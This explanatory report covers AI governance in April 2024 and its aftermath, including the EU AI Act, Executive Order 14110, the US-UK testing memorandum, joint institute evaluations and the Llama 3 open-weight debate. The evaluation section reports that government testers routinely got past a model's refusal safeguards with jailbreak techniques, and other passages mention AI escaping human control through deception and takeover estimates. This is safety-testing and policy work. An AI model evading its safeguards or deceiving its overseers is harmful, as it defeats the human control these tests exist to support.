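# AI governance worldwide in April 2024

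## How was AI governed around the world in April 2024?

AI governance consists of the laws, official orders, technical standards and agreements that governments use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. The subject existed before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but that release made it urgent, and most of the arrangements in place in April 2024 were less than a year old. Governments used three kinds of tool: binding laws, orders from a head of government to the civil service, and voluntary promises.

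The biggest events of the month came from the United States and the United Kingdom. On 1 April the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of shared plans, normally not legally binding) on testing advanced AI models. On 18 April Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama 3 models for anyone to download. In the last days of April, US agencies met a 180-day deadline President Biden had set. They set up a Homeland Security advisory board and produced four draft guidance documents, among other things.

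An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts their use and the training data stay private. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can say exactly what the finished model will be able to do. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is a guide for organisations, organised under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

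| April 2024 | Event | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | US and UK sign a memorandum on testing AI models | Nothing in law; both governments state an intention |
| 4–5 | US and EU ministers meet in Leuven, Belgium | Two government AI offices promise to exchange scientific information |
| 7 | Canada announces C$2.4 billion for AI | The government promises money; companies get no new duties |
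| 16 | Four US senators publish a licensing framework | Nothing; the senators invite comments |
| 18 | Senators introduce the Future of AI Innovation Act; Meta releases Llama 3 | Nothing unless Congress passes the bill; Llama users must accept Meta's licence |
| 19 | Japan publishes AI guidelines for business | Nothing; companies may follow them or not |
| 24 | European Parliament approves the corrected AI Act | Nothing yet; the first duties begin in February 2025 |
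| 26 | US and China agree to hold talks on AI; Homeland Security names its AI board | The two governments are to meet; the board only advises |
| 27 | Executive Order 14110 reaches its 180-day deadline | Federal agencies must have finished a list of tasks |
| 29 | NIST publishes four drafts | Nothing; NIST invites comments |
| 29–30 | Vienna hosts a conference on autonomous weapons | Nothing; states discuss a possible treaty |

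Only one row lists a government-imposed legal duty that took effect in April 2024, and that duty applied to government agencies, not AI companies.

### Binding law in the EU and China

The European Union was furthest along with a general law. Its AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Companies that supply high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the systems.

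The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. Parliament and the member states added one. According to the European Parliament's March 2024 press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the chapter requires developers to comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training content. Developers of models powerful enough to pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate them, reduce those risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

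The EU's AI Act was not yet binding in April 2024. Parliament had approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but lawyers and translators had not finished checking the text. The corrected version came before members on 24 April. Nobody objected, which was enough to validate it, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). The Council, made up of member states' ministers, still had to agree, and did so on 21 May (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*). The Act entered into force on 1 August. Companies could already read in April when its provisions would apply. The bans would start six months after entry into force, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most of the rest after two years or more.

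As of December 2026, the bans and the rules for general-purpose AI apply, but other duties have been delayed, partly because technical standards were late. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, then an extended deadline in August 2025.

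China already had rules in force for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures in July 2023 that took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or in-house tools. A provider must respect intellectual property in its training data, label synthetic images and video, and keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. For a public chatbot, these two requirements work much like a licence, though they are aimed at political content at least as much as the safety of the model.

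### Executive Order 14110

The US Congress had passed nothing comparable. Instead, Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot give the president new powers over private companies, so any duties it placed on companies had to rest on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which covers industry and national defence. A later president can also cancel an executive order with a signature. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the legal database CounselStack.

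The order's strictest part concerned *dual-use foundation models*. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) covers broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health and safety. It gives examples of the threat: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Companies that were developing such models, or planned to, had to report to the government on:

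- their training activities and how they protected them against attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm.

The order required a company to disclose an alarming test result but did not stop it from releasing the model anyway.

It is hard to tell from a definition like that which models it covers, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which would apply until the Commerce Department replaced them. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if the machines sat in one data centre on a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster exactly at that limit would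 need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold for a model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic.

A fixed threshold, set in operations, becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that favours stronger regulation, cited an estimate by the think tank CNAS that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations needed, but some comes from better algorithms, which let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations and so stay under the threshold.

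Most of the order consisted of dated tasks for agencies. The main ones on safety and security were these:

- **90 days (28 January 2024).** Commerce was to start the company reports and propose a rule under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who train large models. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power and water, were to assess the risks of AI there.
- **150 days (28 March).** The Treasury was to publish a report on how banks and other financial institutions can manage AI-related cybersecurity risks.
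- **180 days (27 April).** Homeland Security was to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and to evaluate how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Homeland Security and the Pentagon were each to complete a trial of AI for finding flaws in government software.
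- **270 days (26 July).** NIST was to issue guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming. Commerce was to report to the president on open-weight models.

Two of the results that arrived at the end of April were not tied to the 180-day deadline, because the order set no date for the Homeland Security board and NIST's guidance on generative AI and secure development was not due until July. Biden also intended some of the voluntary guidance to become mandatory. White House officials had 240 days after the infrastructure guidelines were completed to coordinate steps toward requiring all or part of them.

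Binding rules came sooner for the US government's own use of AI, and they were stricter than any federal rules for private developers. In late March the White House announced that agencies had reported completing every 90-day and 150-day task, and its budget office issued a policy on AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place, such as testing and human oversight. They had to stop using any system that lacked them by then, unless agency leadership justified an exception.

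### The promises made at Bletchley

The third tool dates from 1 and 2 November 2023, when the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. On the second day, the UK launched an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own institute that week, to be housed within NIST.

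The British institute grew out of a task force that had existed for four months. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before and after release and examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme" case of humanity losing control of AI. It began with two partners, the American institute and the government of Singapore. Companies at the summit accepted the idea of *pre-deployment testing*, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it.

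Neither institute had the legal power to make a company share a model. A company that shared a model only after releasing it, or never shared it, faced only some bad publicity. By the end of April, the Center for AI Safety was complaining that several developers had done this. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

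### Other governments that month

The new institutes soon became a channel for diplomacy. On 4 and 5 April, American and European ministers met in Leuven for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the two sides had set up in 2021. There the US AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office, the Commission body that now enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, promised to start a regular dialogue. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) lists benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends as its topics. They committed only to exchanging scientific information, and while the AI Office was to become a regulator, the US institute could only make requests. They held the first session in Washington on 11 July, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024).

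On 7 April 2024, Canada's then Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a C$2.4 billion AI package (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Of this, C$2 billion was for computing power for Canadian researchers and companies, C$300 million was for start-ups and firms that wanted to adopt AI, and C$50 million was for retraining workers. Another C$50 million, about 2% of the total, was for a planned Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute opened on 12 November 2024, with the money spread over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and the OECD lists it as active. The remaining C$5.1 million was for an office to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament that died when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025.

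Japan chose to govern AI through guidance. On 19 April, its economy and communications ministries published *AI Guidelines for Business*, which merged several earlier sets of advice into one document for companies that develop, supply or use AI. The guidelines carry no penalties, and neither does the AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025.

On 26 April, at the end of a visit to Beijing, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the United States and China would hold their first government talks on AI within weeks. The announcement committed them only to a meeting, which took place in Geneva on 14 May and ended without a joint statement. The Center for AI Safety recalled earlier rumours that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping would agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control when they met in November 2023, but they made no such commitment then. In November 2024, the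 two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Austria also hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April, attended by more than 140 countries. In its closing summary, Austria urged states to negotiate binding rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The summary had no legal force, and the United States and other major powers had long resisted a ban. A few weeks earlier, two Israeli news outlets had reported that Israel's army used a system named Lavender to rank people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that an officer sometimes checked a target for only seconds. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. According to the news reports, a person still approved each strike, so a treaty on fully autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender.

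The UK had relied on promises from developers, but the same newsletter reported that the government was considering a law that would make leading developers run safety tests and share information about their models with governments. There was no bill at that point. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 spoke of similar legislation in its first King's Speech, also without publishing a bill.

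### Bills in Washington and California

On 16 April, US Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed that the federal government license the most advanced models. According to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the plan was limited to models "still yet to be developed". It used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations and also required that a model be general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

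The full text, held in AGORA's online archive of AI policy as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), proposes oversight from the supply of computing hardware to a model's release. Firms that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would notify an oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse, and protect the model against theft. The developer would also need a licence before release. Licences could be tiered by risk, so that a low-risk model might be released with open weights while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The Center for AI Safety described the plan as requiring a licence for training as well, but the senators' text requires only notice at that stage. The senators did not settle who would run the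 scheme, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of existing ones.

This went well beyond the executive order because it would have let an official block a release. But it was narrower in covering only misuse by people, while the order also counted escape from human control among the dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about uncontrollable AI for two decades, praised the framework in MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but asked that it also address loss of control. It argued that an AI system that escaped control could be catastrophic even if its users meant well.

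The senators did not turn the framework into a bill until December. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes an AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the date of introduction as 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and every unfinished bill lapsed, so the bill never had a realistic chance of passing.

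The Future of AI Innovation Act was more modest and got further. It would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law, giving it a firmer legal basis than an administration's decision, with a mandate to develop tests and voluntary standards. Developers would have had no new duties. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4178* (2024) was introduced on 18 April with nine sponsors from both parties, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. A committee sent it to the full Senate on 18 December, too late for a vote, and it lapsed as well.

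US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act around the end of April. The bill would have required NIST to add flaws in AI systems to its national database of software vulnerabilities, and a new public database would have collected reports of AI incidents. The National Security Agency would have set up a centre for AI security. The bill placed duties only on government agencies, so companies would have reported voluntarily.

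The proposal that came closest to binding AI companies was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024 and which was moving through committees in April. Like the Senate framework, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it relied on lawsuits instead of licences. A developer would certify that it had assessed and reduced the risk of catastrophic harm, and the state could sue if the developer broke the law. The Center for AI Safety recommended the bill in its newsletter, but its lobbying arm was also one of the bill's sponsors. Both chambers passed an amended version in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law by the same senator, SB 53, which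 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

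## What did the US and UK agree on safety testing, and did they do it?

Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, and it took effect at once. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary it published the next day, lists what the two countries' AI safety institutes "intend to" do together:

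- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information about all their activities, within the limits of national law and of contracts.

The two governments also planned to seek similar arrangements with other countries and to work on international standards for testing.

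Diplomats choose verbs like "intend" carefully because they create no legal obligation. Treaties usually say the parties "shall" do something, and a state that fails to do it breaks international law. If a government only "intends" to do something, it can change its mind, and the other government can complain but has no legal claim. The items are also loosely worded. For example, the institutes could keep a promise to explore staff exchanges by discussing them once. The joint test is the easiest item for an outsider to check because it is the only one with a number attached.

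The limit on sharing information matters because a developer that volunteers an unreleased model for testing can require confidentiality. A company could let the British institute test a model but forbid it to share the results with the Americans.

The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described the institutes working "seamlessly" with one another. Donelan told MPs on 16 April that the British institute was already conducting the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). But no company signed the memorandum, so the institutes still could not compel any company to cooperate.

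### The US institute's new leaders

Also on 16 April, Raimondo added five people to the leadership of the American institute, which already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety drew attention. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. He had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend. There he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project to test companies' models from outside,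 which became a separate organisation, METR.

Raimondo called the appointees the best in their fields. The press was more interested in Christiano's predictions. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline. He had said on a podcast the year before that the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level was 50/50, and that the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people was 10–20%. SiliconANGLE noted that other people think such fears are overblown and worry that stark predictions could hold back development.

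That worry was weaker because the institute was not a regulator. Christiano's job was to measure what models can do, and he was one of the few people who had already set up an organisation to do that.

### Had the companies promised access?

Within weeks, the British institute appeared to have few unreleased models to test. At the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that leading AI companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. In late April, Politico reported that only London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the Center for AI Safety, which summarised the story under a headline about AI labs failing to uphold their commitments. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without giving the institute any time to test it.

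The companies gave several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said that Anthropic was discussing with the institute how it might work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not satisfy separate requirements in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. People at other companies cited the risk of leaking trade secrets and delaying a release. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the US had just agreed to work with the UK on testing, though that agreement covered the two governments' own plans and could not oblige Meta to show its models to either of them.

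Some people who followed AI policy then looked for the promise that had reportedly been broken and could not find it. No named company committed in the plan published at the summit to submitting its future models to the British institute. One of these people added that staff at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had told him privately that the Politico story was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. He wrote that they could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. Others replied that the companies must have known the government believed it had a commitment, and should have corrected that belief if it was mistaken.

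The private denials are weak evidence because they are anonymous and second-hand. The missing text matters more, because without it nobody can show that a company broke its word. Still, Clark and Clegg spoke on the record, and neither described a system in which the British institute routinely saw models before the public did.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

By the autumn of 2024 the institutes had agreements with leading developers. Anthropic gave both institutes access to its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October. They tested the model separately, compared methods and interpretations, and gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. The institutes published the results on 19 November.

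According to the technical report by the two institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), staff first ran a small set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the test that could make the model appear less capable than it was. They corrected the prompts and software, then ran the full set. In many of the tests the model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The testers' program sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The program ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished or reached its step limit.

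The institutes ran three publicly available models for comparison: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. These are the main scores in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
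| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the 40 public challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error, which shows how much a score might shift with a different selection of tasks, is about 7 percentage points. The British set had one advantage over the American one because 32 of its 47 challenges had never been published, so the answers were unlikely to be in a model's training data.

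In biology, only the US institute published its findings. It used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which came with scores from human experts with PhDs. On its own, the model did significantly worse than the experts in most categories. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A test of the model alone would have missed this, and anyone trying to misuse a model could give it the same kind of software.

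The institutes also tested the safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Both used publicly known ways of getting round them, and the UK institute added some of its own. The US institute got past the safeguards in most cases, and the UK institute did so routinely. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. NIST noted that developers have defences against misuse besides those built into the model.

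US AISI and UK AISI did not give the model a pass or a fail, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that it was safe or fit for release. They had tested it for a short time and spent far less than it would have cost to hire people for the same tasks, so users with more time and money might get the model to do more.

The second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. It covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, but not safeguards. The version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools, a problem the testers partly worked around. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave each model ten attempts at every cybersecurity challenge and counted it solved if any attempt succeeded. On the 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British set, o1 matched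 the best comparison model at apprentice level, with both solving 46%, but solved fewer of the easier tasks, 79% against 90%.

The 46% is odd given the November results. The comparison models in December were the same four the institutes had run for the Sonnet evaluation, and in November the best of them scored 36% at apprentice level on a British set of the same size and make-up. The models had hardly changed in a month, so the difference probably came from how the institute ran or scored the test.

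### The pilot with Singapore

The Sonnet and o1 evaluations went beyond the memorandum, which promised a joint test only on a publicly accessible model. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They ran this pilot for a new international network of AI safety institutes, which met in San Francisco on 20 November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* does not present the pilot as fulfilling the memorandum, but it fits the description of the promised test, and including Singapore fitted the plan to work with other countries.

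The exercise used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will make something up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model. They wanted to see what happens when three governments run the same test, and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes.

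The three teams' first scores on GSM8K were more than 5 percentage points apart, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how long the model's reasoning could be and how the software picked out the final answer from the text. A model that runs out of space before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

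On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them, and the model scored 82.7. The British gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British results for the same model is wider than four of the five gaps between different models in the Sonnet table above.

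None of these teams was wrong. A simple prompt is suitable for testing what an ordinary user will get, while a carefully refined one is better for testing the most a model can do. But comparing scores from different countries can mislead a government that doesn't know how the foreign score was produced. The network discussed having teams register their methods before testing, and publishing the spread of scores across several prompts instead of a single figure.

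The US institute ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The network suggested that native speakers could help write better tests, which is a reason to involve more countries.

### New names and a new dispute over access

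Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing.

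In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed new agreements to let CAISI review their models before release. Microsoft also signed an agreement with the British institute. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft said it would work with CAISI on shared data sets and repeatable ways to test a system for misuse and unexpected behaviour. It would work with the British institute to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

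British access to American models became uncertain a few months later. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to a limited set of US organisations. It had not submitted the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week, so it had not lost all access to American models. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the US government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos over the summer, and that people in Britain now feared only the US government would test the most advanced models.

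On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It reportedly covered models the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, and Anthropic appeared to have complied.

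A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for going first. The government wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners received a model that might be able to attack them, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". Meta had used much the same argument in 2024 to explain why it dealt with the American institute. The first reason is easier to defend, since a model good at finding security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But it justifies only a short delay, and the reports gave no deadline for the American tests. The White House was not breaking the memorandum, because the published summary did not guarantee the British access to American models.

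On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Access appears to have resumed. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a long document on the model's tests and risks, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the card on testing by the British institute.

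## How did Llama 3 affect the debate over open-weight models?

The British and American institutes had to arrange early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with their developers. For their pilot with Singapore, they could download Llama 3.1. A government can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, but it cannot stop other people from obtaining the model too.

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024. They had 8 billion and 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta (2024) said it had trained them on more than 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, about seven times as many as it used for Llama 2. A model with over 400 billion parameters was still in training.

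Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model on 23 July 2024 as part of Llama 3.1. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) judged it comparable to leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which was closed. Before Llama 3, people debating open weights could assume that any model the public could download would be well behind the best ones, but by July that was much harder to assume.

### Why Llama 3 is not open source

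Meta calls Llama 3 open source, but its licence does not meet the usual standard. That standard, maintained by a nonprofit called the Open Source Initiative, requires a licence to let anyone use the software for any purpose. Companies whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 3's release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which it could refuse. Start-ups that passed that threshold later did not. Nobody could use Llama 3 or its output to improve a rival language model. A use policy also banned some legal activities, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure.

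Meta kept Llama 3's training data private. Outsiders can run and alter the model, but they can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and demand that the user delete the model. But violations are hard to detect because Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so the licence mostly restrains companies whose lawyers check that they comply.

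Meta released three safety tools with the models. Llama Guard 2 is a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Code Shield filters out insecure code that a model writes. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tests that measure, for example, how readily a model helps with a cyberattack. Meta described this as a "system-level approach" in which developers build the safeguards their own product needs. The tools help developers who want a safe product, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

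### Did the compute thresholds cover Llama?

Meta published enough about Llama 3 for anyone to estimate its training compute. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For the 70-billion model this gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

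| Model | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with the US 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

The last figure matches the one the Llama Team reported. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter model can be roughly checked against numbers Meta published. Meta reported 6.4 million hours of chip time in the model card and, in the announcement, about 400 trillion operations per second per chip at peak efficiency. Multiplying the two gives 9.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold even though it is probably too high, since it assumes peak efficiency throughout.

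None of the three models used enough computing power in training to reach the US reporting threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would have needed more than a trillion parameters to reach it. The Llama models were also below the thresholds in the Senate licensing framework and California's SB 1047. If one had crossed the US reporting threshold, Meta would have had to tell the government how it protected the weights, even though it was about to publish them.

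The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it almost fourfold. The AI Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risks, which triggers extra duties. The Act exempts open models from some other requirements, but not if they pose systemic risks. None of this affected the release, because the Act was not yet in force. The duty to reduce risks is harder to carry out for an open-weight model, because if Meta discovers a new danger, it can change its next model but not the copies people already have.

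### The arguments for and against open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out the case for openness two months before Llama 3 appeared. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in the debate, such as Meta, Mozilla AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the paper also describes the limits of the benefits of openness.

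One benefit of open weights is more competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and the first two Llama 3 models took more than twice as many chip-hours on newer chips. A start-up that builds on Llama avoids that expense, but it still has to buy or rent chips, and open weights don't change how few companies supply them.

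Open weights help researchers because some work on how models function is impossible without them. Researchers can also keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model so that others can repeat their experiments, whereas a closed model can become unavailable when its developer retires it. Without the training data, however, they often can't tell where a model's biases came from or whether the data included the test questions.

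Local control matters most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending any data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its needs, or to a language the developer neglected.

Meta was the best-known corporate advocate of open weights, though it had no seat on the Homeland Security board named that month. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put most weight on the danger of concentrated power. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the day Meta released Llama 3, he said he worried less about widely available AI than about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government or a company. He also said Meta would benefit from other people's improvements to its models.

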